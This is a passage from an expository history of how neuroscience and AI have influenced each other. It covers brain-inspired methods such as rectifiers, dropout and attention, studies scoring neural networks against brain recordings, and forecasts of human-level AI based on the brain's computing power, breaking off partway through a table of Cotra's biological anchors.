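In 2012 a much larger convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained its 60 million weights on 1.3 million images (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the competition's test photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. After that, a new method could spread quickly if it improved a benchmark score, whatever its origin.

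| Method | Reason its inventors or early advocates gave | Influential result | Brain research in the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified units (common from about 2011) | They respond more like real neurons, and errors pass back through them easily | Error on distorted handwritten characters fell from 36.5 to 32.6 percent | Yes, alongside mathematics |
| Dropout (2012) | It stops units relying too heavily on one another | ImageNet error fell from 48.6 to 42.4 percent | No |
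| Attention (2014) | Squeezing a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers loses information | English–French translation score rose from 17.8 to 26.8 | No |
| Batch normalization (2015) | It keeps each layer's inputs steady while earlier layers change | Same ImageNet accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps | No |
| Transformer (2017) | Reading words one after another prevents parallel computation | English–German translation score of 28.4, over 2 points above the previous best | No |
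| Next-word training followed by fine-tuning (GPT, 2018) | Unlabelled text is plentiful and labelled examples are scarce | Best results on 9 of 12 language tasks | No |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (2017) | People can often judge a good result more easily than define one | In 2022, people preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion | Only through the older history of reinforcement learning |

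(The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.)

Rectified units have the best claim to a biological justification. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, pointed out that only an estimated 1 to 4 percent of the brain's neurons are active at any time. The S-shaped curves then in use either kept most units partly active or treated strong inhibition as a strong negative output, which real neurons don't produce. When Glorot and colleagues trained networks from random weights, rectified units outperformed the standard curve on all four image datasets they tested. Fukushima had used a rectifier earlier, in the neocognitron's S-cells.

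The biology doesn't fully explain the improvement. Glorot and colleagues also tried a smoothed rectifier, which also responds weakly to inhibition but never reaches exactly zero. It beat the standard curve on two collections and lost on the other two, so the exact zeros seem to help. Glorot and colleagues suggested a mathematical reason, that errors can pass undiminished through whichever units are active. Accuracy began to fall only when more than about 85 percent of the units were silent, so matching the brain's 96 to 99 percent would not have been best.

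Normalization was closer to neuroscience in its early forms than it is now. LeCun and colleagues adapted a method from models of vision that compares each unit with its neighbours, so that a feature stands out only if it is stronger than its surroundings. They tested it on photographs of 101 kinds of object. With random, untrained filters, it raised accuracy from 33.7 to 62.9 percent. When they trained the filters, the gain was only about five points, from 59.5 to 64.7 percent. AlexNet's designers used a related scheme, which they compared to inhibition between neighbouring neurons, and found that it lowered the error rate by a little over one point. But in 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford found no benefit from it in their deeper networks, and left it out.

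Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization at Google the following year. It rescales each unit's total using that total's average and spread over a batch of training examples, which a neuron has no obvious way to do. Later experiments cast doubt on Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of why it works, but engineers kept using it because it made training faster.

Dropout succeeded as an engineering method before it was explained by analogy with the brain. During training, it switches off a random half of the hidden units for each example, so no unit can depend on particular others. After training, all the units are active but their outgoing weights are halved. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) described this as a computationally efficient way to average a huge number of networks. They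 compared it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well only together. Seven years later, *Continuous Dropout* (2019) noted that nobody had explained dropout from the perspective of the brain and proposed "a strong analogy" with the way neurons fire. Its modified version improved test results.

### Attention without neuroscience

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced "attention", a term that suggests psychology, to solve a problem in translation. Earlier networks compressed the source sentence into a single list of numbers, however long the sentence was. Their network could instead draw on every source word and calculate how much weight to give each one. Bahdanau later recalled that Bengio supplied the word "attention" near the end of the writing. He also recalled that he had been thinking of how his eyes moved between the two texts when he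 practised translation at school, an inspiration that involved no knowledge of neurons.

In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", a network needs to connect "it" with "cat". In a transformer, the network calculates one list of numbers for "it" (the query) and another for each word it might draw on (the keys). It multiplies the matching numbers and adds them up to get a score for each word. Suppose "cat" scores 2 and "slept" scores 0, and ignore the other words. The network converts the scores into shares with the exponential function:

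- "cat": e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88
- "slept": e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 1 / 8.39 = 0.12

It then mixes a third list from each word (the values) in these proportions, so the new representation of "it" comes mostly from "cat". The proportions depend on the sentence, unlike the weights of an ordinary unit, which are fixed after training.

In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, built the transformer by keeping attention and removing the loops that had carried information from one word to the next. Loops are common in the brain and had been central to McCulloch and Pitts's account of memory, so removing them made the network less like a brain. It also let computers process all the words of a training text at once instead of in order, which suited graphics processors and made training on enormous amounts of text practical.

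### Dopamine and prediction errors

Ideas also travelled from engineering to neuroscience, most successfully in the study of reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, partly from psychologists' theories of how animals learn that one event predicts another. A learner keeps an estimate V of the reward it expects from each situation. After each step it calculates a prediction error:

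δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived. (The full version also gives less weight to distant rewards.) If δ is positive, things are going better than expected, and the learner raises V(now).

Suppose an animal sees a light at unpredictable times, and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. At first it expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1. After training, the light itself raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, and the juice is no surprise:

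| | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 |
| After training | 1 | 0 |
| After training, no juice | 1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz had found this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired instead at the signal that predicted the juice, and they briefly fell silent if the juice did not come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the neurons encode a temporal-difference error. The formula explained why a reward could stop exciting these neurons once it was expected, and it made testable predictions.

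A later exchange between the two fields began entirely in engineering. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind improved scores on Atari video games by training a network to predict the whole range of rewards it might get instead of just the average. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice respond as if they were using different predictions of the same reward, some higher and some lower, as they would in a system that learned the range. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued for a rival theory in 2022, reporting that dopamine release in mice better fits a rule in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its likely cause.

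### Two professions

Glorot and colleagues opened their paper by saying why machine learning and computational neuroscience used different models. Machine learning researchers want efficient systems that do well on new examples, while computational neuroscientists want to explain data and guide experiments.

The institutions grew apart too. Neural Information Processing Systems, the conference where LeCun and colleagues presented their digit reader, began in 1987 as a meeting for people interested in either biological or artificial networks. Computational neuroscientists set up their own conference, Cosyne, in 2004, and machine learning gradually took over most of the older one. After AlexNet, technology companies competed for people who could train large networks. Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun the same year. A doctoral student in machine learning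 could now build a career on benchmark results without taking a course in biology. Neuroscientists still depended mainly on public and charitable money and on years of laboratory work. Some people crossed over, such as Demis Hassabis, who took a doctorate in neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind.

### The case for going back to the brain

Hassabis and three colleagues argued in 2017 that neuroscience had contributed more to AI than engineers remembered. One of their examples was DeepMind's 2015 network for playing Atari games. When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, fire again in the same order as during the run. The network similarly stored its past moves and kept training on random samples of them.

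This "experience replay" clearly improved the network's play. In the game Breakout, it scored about 317 points with replay and about 10 without it. But Long-Ji Lin had used replay in 1992 to get more learning out of limited experience, and DeepMind's researchers also had a statistical reason to use it, because successive screens of a game are nearly identical and training on them in order is unstable. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether engineers needed the research on rats to think of replay.

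In 2023, a group of 27 researchers, including Bengio and LeCun, called for a much larger research programme under the name NeuroAI. They wanted AI researchers to study abilities that animals share, such as moving through an unfamiliar place and coping with the unexpected, and to test machines on them. These are sensible targets, since machines that write well may still handle physical tasks badly. But this was a research proposal, and it did not include a new system to compare with a transformer.

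Designers of neuromorphic chips argue that borrowing from the brain's physical organization can save energy. Neurons are silent most of the time, when they use comparatively little energy, and each stores what it has learned at its own synapses. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons that communicated by pulses, and it used about 0.07 watts. Intel's Hala Point system of 2024 had 1.15 billion neurons and drew up to 2,600 watts. Neither displaced graphics processors for training large models. IBM's later NorthPole chip dropped the pulses but kept memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. On a standard image-recognition network, it processed 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a graphics processor made with similar technology. Its placement of memory resembles the synapse, but engineers also knew from their own measurements that moving data wastes energy.

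In September 2025, a Chinese group released SpikingBrain, a language model that uses pulses. They converted an existing transformer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, through further training, and recovered about 90 percent of its performance. On an input of four million tokens (words or pieces of words), SpikingBrain produced its first token more than 100 times faster. Most of that speed came from a form of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and engineers had developed such methods without using pulses. The group ran the model on ordinary graphics processors and could only estimate how much energy pulses would save on suitable chips.

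In April 2026, *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* argued that "brain-inspired" is too vague to be informative, since it could refer to a single cell, a region or a pattern of behaviour. The essay also argued that even a successful design takes so much debugging and tuning that the inspiration may deserve little of the credit, and that hundreds of equally brain-inspired ideas fail without anyone hearing of them. It gives no count of these failures, but the point about selection is fair and applies to ideas from any source.

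The company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in June 2025. Its designers cited the different speeds at which brain regions work, and gave the model a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. With 27 million weights, it scored 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. Some commercial language models thousands of times its size scored lower.

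The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 32 percent on puzzles it had kept secret. It then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, and the score changed by only about five points. Much more of the performance came from running the network repeatedly on its own draft answer and from training on many altered copies of the puzzles. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung dropped the biological argument and the second module, kept the repetition, and scored 45 percent with a network of 7 million weights. Much larger transformers still did far better. That December the foundation measured about 90 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at nearly $12 a puzzle.

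## Measuring how far trained networks resemble brains, 2014 to 2026

By the time AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, most people who built image recognizers no longer cared whether their networks worked like brains, but neuroscientists did. In 2014 they reported that networks selected only for recognizing objects predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex better than models designed to explain that activity. This revived the claim that neural networks are brain models and gave researchers a way to measure the resemblance.

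### Scoring a network against a brain

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Show a set of pictures or sentences to an animal or a person and record the brain's responses.
2. Give the same items to a trained network and record the activity of the units in one layer.
3. Using some of the items, fit a linear map. For each recorded neuron, this means finding the weights that bring a weighted sum of the units' activity as close as possible to the neuron's responses.
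4. Keep those weights fixed, predict the responses to the remaining items, and compare the predictions with the recordings.

Suppose the layer has two units. A photograph of a chair produces activities of 1 and 0, and the neuron fires 30 times a second. A photograph of a boat produces 0 and 1, and the neuron fires 10 times a second. The fitted weights are then 30 and 10. If a new photograph produces activities of 1 and 0.5, the map predicts 35 impulses a second. (Real studies use hundreds of units and often thousands of pictures, and no set of weights fits perfectly.)

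The network doesn't change during the fitting. But the map can mix the network's units in any proportions, so its predictions can be good even if no single unit behaves like the neuron.

A neuron also responds a little differently each time it receives the same picture, and no model can predict the random part. The noise ceiling is the best score that a perfect model could get in spite of this. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the formula for the simplest case, in which the experimenter averages n repetitions of each item:

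ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n))

Here S is the variation that the items cause and N is the random variation. If N is four times S, the ceiling is 0.45 for a single presentation, 0.71 for the average of four and 0.89 for the average of 16. Researchers usually divide a model's correlation with the recordings by the ceiling, so a correlation of 0.36 under a ceiling of 0.45 becomes a score of 80 percent. They can't observe S and N separately, so they have to estimate the ceiling from the recordings, and underestimating it inflates every score.

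### Monkeys looking at chairs and boats

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded neural activity in two macaques. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway for recognizing objects, and 128 sites in V4, an area that sends signals to IT. The monkeys saw 5,760 pictures of objects such as animals, chairs, faces and planes, each for a tenth of a second. The objects varied in size, position and angle, and appeared against unrelated backgrounds.

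The experimenters first tested thousands of small convolutional networks with random filters. Networks that sorted the objects more accurately also tended to predict the IT recordings better. The correlation was 0.55 among randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among designs optimized for accuracy. Some of the designs optimized for accuracy predicted the recordings as well as designs optimized to predict them.

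Yamins and colleagues then used a different set of objects to select a larger network with four layers. Its top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variation at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted V4 better than the top layer did, explaining 51.7 percent. A hypothetical model given only the category of every object predicted the IT neurons less well than the network did, so the match wasn't just a result of the network and the cortex both distinguishing object categories.

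Yamins and colleagues concluded that evolution and development had shaped the visual cortex for recognition, and that a network selected for the same ability acquires similar intermediate stages. They used the monkeys' data only to fit the final map from network to neurons, but they tested only convolutional networks, which they considered biologically plausible. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) compared monkey recordings with computer-vision networks that also had layers resembling Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. The early results therefore supported a combination of layered structure and training for recognition, but couldn't show that training alone would have been enough.

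### Language models and readers

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the same method to 43 language models. The best overall was GPT2-XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had released in 2019. They used three existing sets of recordings, two of them from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen:

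| Recordings | What people did | Noise ceiling (correlation) | GPT2-XL's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Read short passages, one sentence at a time | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Electrodes on the brain | Read separate sentences, one word at a time | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| fMRI | Listened to stories of about five minutes | 0.20 | 32% |

The ceilings are very low, so "close to 100 percent" does not mean a nearly complete model of the language system. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the readings (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The ceiling in one set of IT recordings, by comparison, was 0.82. The percentages also can't be compared directly with those of 2014, which are based on variation rather than correlation. On the correlation scale, the 48.5 percent for IT would be about 70 percent.

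Models that better predicted the next word in a text tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction. They also found that an untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, reached about 51 percent of the ceiling, and suggested that its architecture already had something in common with the brain.

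Models that predict words could fit the brain even if the brain doesn't predict words. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes that a network learning to predict words has to discover many features of language, and that these may help predict brain activity whatever the brain does with them. A comparison of Mandarin, English and French listeners gives some support to this explanation. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), transformers predicted brain activity in all three languages, but a measure of how surprising each word was didn't reproduce the way their scores rose and fell from layer to layer.

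### Sentence length and position

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a more damaging criticism using the same three sets of recordings. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) starts with how the earlier study chose its test sentences.

An fMRI signal changes slowly, so two neighbouring sentences produce similar readings whatever they mean. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours in the training set. To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no linguistic information, which represented only which passage a sentence belonged to and how close it was to the other sentences there. With random assignment, this model predicted the fMRI readings for the passages better than GPT2-XL did.

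They then kept every passage entirely in one set or the other. GPT2-XL explained 3 to 4 percent of the variation in the readings, without correction for noise. The group tested how much of this they could explain with three simple features: the number of words in the sentence, its position in the passage, and a list of numbers for each word that stayed the same in every context, with pronouns replaced by the nouns they stand for. Together these features accounted for 81 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 90 percent in the other.

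Sentence length and position alone accounted for nearly everything that the *untrained* GPT2-XL explained. An untrained network can carry this information for uninteresting reasons. Its units have a slightly positive average output, so summing their activity across words gives a larger total for a longer sentence. The network also labels each word with its place in the text. This result removes most of the support for the idea that the transformer's architecture is brain-like before training.

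The other two sets of recordings gave the language model even less support. In the electrode data, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 82 percent of what the trained model explained. For the stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

A fixed list of numbers for a word reflects what the word means, so the brain readings still contain information about meaning that a model can pick up. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that complex features might add much more in studies with many hours of recordings from each person. But their analysis contradicts the claim that GPT2-XL explains nearly everything explainable about reading a sentence.

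The ceilings in the 2021 study may also have been too low. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated them by predicting one person's readings from those of others, then extrapolating to an infinitely large group. Maier and colleagues tested this method on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling, and found that it would underestimate the ceiling when brains are organized differently from one another. They didn't test it on recordings of people using language, so the size of the error there is unknown.

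### Do more capable networks still fit better?

In both the 2014 and 2021 studies, networks that performed better at their tasks also predicted brain activity better. If that had continued, engineers would have produced better and better models of the brain just by improving performance.

For vision, the match between networks and the brain stopped improving as networks became more accurate. Researchers can follow the trend on Brain-Score, an online leaderboard that tests submitted networks against private data from dozens of experiments. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that the best fits to IT cortex improved until networks classified about 70 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly and explained about half of the neural variation. More accurate networks fitted worse. In a second set of IT recordings, EVA-02,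 a 2023 network that recognizes objects better than people do, fitted no better than a small network from 2019.

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. They found that brain scores rose with more training images and computing power, then levelled off. They didn't find the decline that Linsley and colleagues describe. The curve they fitted to their results can level off but can't fall, which may be part of the reason. But when they plotted brain scores directly against accuracy, the most accurate networks clustered near the top and didn't show a decline. The two studies used different recordings and different selections of networks, and it is still unsettled whether brain scores fall or only stop improving. Either way, engineers can no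 longer expect to improve a model of the visual cortex just by making a network better at recognition.

Gokce and colleagues also found that CORnet-S, a network whose design imitates the visual pathway, scored well after very little training, while transformers started far behind. With enough training the transformers could overtake it, so a brain-like design mainly made up for a shortage of data. The largest gains in score came from using more brain recordings to fit the linear map. This doesn't change the network, so the scores partly reflect how much recording data was used.

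*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion weights did as well as models with 14 billion, though models with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. The experimenters also compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely or deleting the smallest ones. This damaged their handling of grammar and of links between sentences, but usually didn't change how well they predicted the recordings. A test that misses such damage isn't a sensitive measure of whether a model processes language as people do. However, the models received at most 20 words of context, so a larger model couldn't score higher by keeping track of a long story.

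Size can also raise a score artificially, because a larger network provides more numbers for fitting the linear map. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that controlled for this by comparing trained networks with untrained ones of the same dimensions. With that control, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed, though other experiments in the same review found that larger models fit better. These results don't show how the leading commercial models would score, because the method needs access to a network's internal activity and the owners of those models don't publish the weights.

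### Cats with elephant skin

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues objected to scoring networks by how well they predict brain responses to ordinary photographs. Many features occur together in such photographs. An elephant's outline comes with wrinkled grey skin, so a network that relies on skin can predict the activity of neurons that respond to outlines. Psychologists separate such features by changing one and keeping the other constant. Bowers and his colleagues reviewed experiments of this kind and found that networks with high brain scores failed to reproduce most of the human results.

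In one of the clearest of these experiments, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people chose either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so about 22 percent of the time.

Linsley and colleagues found a similar mismatch by asking people to mark the parts of a photograph that help identify the object. The network that matched people's choices most closely captured about half of the variation in them, and more accurate networks matched them less closely. Some of these more accurate networks relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

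Bowers's critics had two main replies. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so a failed test counts against one network and not against the approach. James DiCarlo, Yamins and others pointed out that a serious rival to these networks has to predict the response to any image, which most psychological theories of vision can't do.

Researchers have also repaired some of the failures. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on pictures with misleading textures, and it then chose the shape about 81 percent of the time. In 2023 a Google transformer with 22 billion weights reached 87 percent. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the regions that people had marked, the networks also fit IT cortex better. So the failures aren't built into neural networks, but the need for these repairs weakens the original explanation that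 training for recognition produces brain-like vision by itself. Many visual illusions are also still hard to reproduce without special additions.

### Grid cells on demand

Rats and other mammals have neurons called grid cells. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many evenly spaced places, which form a triangular pattern on the floor. From 2018, several groups reported that units with similar patterns appeared in networks trained to track position from speed and direction. This suggested that brains have grid cells because navigation requires them.

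Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete at MIT checked this in 2022 by analysing more than 11,000 such networks with different designs. Trafton reports in *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* that the grid patterns appeared only under very specific constraints that biological systems don't have. The networks learned to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire in one part of a room. One constraint was that each simulated cell had to have a ring of suppression around its preferred spot. Schaeffer said that researchers had needed to "bake in" the result.

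Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had trained some of the earlier networks, replied that their mathematical theory already predicted which targets would produce grids and which wouldn't, so the thousands of networks without grids were to be expected. This is a good defence of the theory, but in making it they concede that learning to navigate isn't enough to produce grid cells. Someone now has to show that real brains meet the extra conditions.

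The dispute also shows why the number of designs a group tried matters. If researchers adjust a network until it looks like the brain and report only the final version, the resemblance is weak evidence. The 2014 monkey study is less open to this criticism because Yamins and colleagues reported how the fit varied across thousands of designs, including the poor ones.

### Imitating a single neuron

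In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell in a rat's cortex, including its branching dendrites. They sent random patterns of pulses to its synapses and trained networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when the cell would fire. A network needed five to eight layers to imitate the cell accurately.

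They then removed NMDA receptors, which make the combined effect of neighbouring inputs on a dendrite more than additive, from the simulated synapses. One hidden layer was now enough. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the dendrites, which the standard artificial unit leaves out. This is strong evidence that a single unit is a poor substitute for a pyramidal cell, and a reason to be cautious about estimates of the brain's computing power that count each neuron as one unit.

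It doesn't follow that a neuron does the useful work of a whole deep network. Predicting exactly how a die will tumble takes a great deal of calculation, though the die isn't calculating anything. The brain may not need every detail of the cell's timing, and the experiment didn't test which details matter for behaviour. The number of layers needed also depends on the kind of network. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell with a specially designed unit that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. Beniaguev and colleagues also imitated a simulation rather than a living cell, so their result depends on the simulation's accuracy.

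### What a high score supports

A high brain score on test items properly separated from the training items supports only the claim that the network's activity contains information that also affects the recorded brain responses. A weighted sum is enough to extract that information. According to *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), such a score doesn't show which of a layer's thousands of features carry it. Gokce and colleagues likewise accept that better prediction alone doesn't establish that the mechanisms correspond.

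Researchers can support a stronger claim with tests for which rival explanations predict different results. For example, they can predict a pattern of differences instead of a single high score. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compared six specialized versions of the same language model and reported that each kind of specialist tends to fit the matching brain system better. Simple features such as sentence length could not easily produce that pattern.

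Researchers have also used networks to control brain activity. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images that drove neurons in a monkey's V4 beyond the rates that natural images had produced. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used GPT2-XL to choose sentences that would strongly excite or suppress the human language system, and the sentences had the intended effects in people whose data the team hadn't used to build the model. These results could become useful in medicine, but they don't settle whether the network and the brain arrive at their responses in the same way.

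A brain score is also a poor guide to what a machine will be able to do. After their fit to the visual cortex had stopped improving, image recognizers went on to match and then surpass people at sorting photographs.

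## Forecasting AI from the size of the brain, 1950 to 2026

People who wanted to know when machines would match humans mostly estimated how much computing a brain does, then worked out when a computer would be able to do as much, rather than asking how closely a network resembles a brain. Of the arguments from brains to machines, this one has produced the most definite predictions, and several of the predicted dates have passed.

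### Turing's billion digits

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the lower figures and thought that higher kinds of thinking used only a small part of this capacity. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the game well. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with that much storage would play so well that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

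Turing thought the main problem was programming, and that storage alone wouldn't be enough. He calculated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits a day as he did, would need the whole fifty years of his forecast to write the program. So he suggested building a machine that could learn like a child.

By 2000 an ordinary home computer had about 10⁹ digits of memory, but no program played nearly that well. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen told the language model Llama 3.1 to adopt a human persona, and in five-minute games interrogators took it for the human 56 percent of the time. The model's 405 billion weights normally take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. A much smaller program might be possible, but nobody had found one by 2000. Turing was right that the machine would have to learn, but his storage estimate didn't help him predict when it would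 arrive.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, because he thought scientists understood it well enough to compare it with a computer program. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
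2. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second in all.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should therefore take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The first three steps compare what the retina does with what a program does, so Moravec didn't have to know how much each synapse contributes. But the estimate in the third step may be too low, since some fibres in the frog's eye respond to small dark objects with curved outlines, and detecting those is harder than finding an edge. The fourth step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its size as the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that he had earlier scaled up the same billion by the number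 of neurons instead of by volume, which gave only 10¹³.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used the lower figure and expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2010 and a $10,000 computer to do so by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1998 paper, he used the higher figure and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

Moravec also had evidence that faster hardware led to better AI. Robotics researchers had worked for years with computers that ran about a million instructions a second. In the 1990s their machines became up to a hundred times faster, and robots began to do things like drive long distances at speed. He thought chess also supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower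 to chess. This was weak evidence because nobody had measured that fraction.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's later one. Much of the difference comes from the 200 calculations per second that Kurzweil assumed for each connection. That is about as fast as a typical neuron can fire, and most fire far more slowly. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach his figure in 2023 and to match ten billion brains by 2049. He had already predicted human-level AI by 2029.

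### Carlsmith's powers of ten

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research that is now called Coefficient Giving, published a much more careful estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One of them counts the signals that cross synapses and asks how many simple calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication, a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one:

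| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 100 |
| **Operations per second** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The range in each row looks reasonable, but together the ranges leave the total uncertain by a factor of 10,000. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take almost 27 years to fall by that factor. The middle of the total's range, counting in powers of ten, is 10¹⁵.

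The last factor is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour a computer would have to imitate. If it needed a deep network for every neuron, like the one David Beniaguev and his colleagues used to imitate one simulated cell, the total would be far higher.

In his other methods, Carlsmith scales up from programs that do the work of a part of the brain, as Moravec had done, or looks for limits in the brain's communication and energy use. By the laws of physics, erasing one binary digit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ digits a second. This energy limit doesn't narrow the estimate much, since neurons are far less efficient.

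Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. His estimate concerns the hardware that could run a program as capable as a person, so it can't be used to forecast when such a program will exist.

### From running a brain to training one

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to use Carlsmith's figure to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Since modern networks learn their abilities, she asked how much computing it would take to *train* such a system.

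One of her approaches starts by supposing that a transformative network needs ten times Carlsmith's central figure, or 10¹⁶ operations for each second it runs. It then needs a number of training examples that depends on its size, about 22 trillion in a typical case. Finally, each example takes time, because the network has to act for a while before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra called this the effective horizon. With a horizon of 32 seconds, training takes

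10¹⁶ × 32 × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ operations

GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, had taken about 3 × 10²³.

Cotra didn't know how long the horizon should be, or whether brain size was the right starting point, so she combined six "biological anchors":

| Anchor | Assumption | Typical training requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does while a person grows up, with a large allowance for less efficient machines | 10²⁸ | 5% |
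| Short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The network has about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
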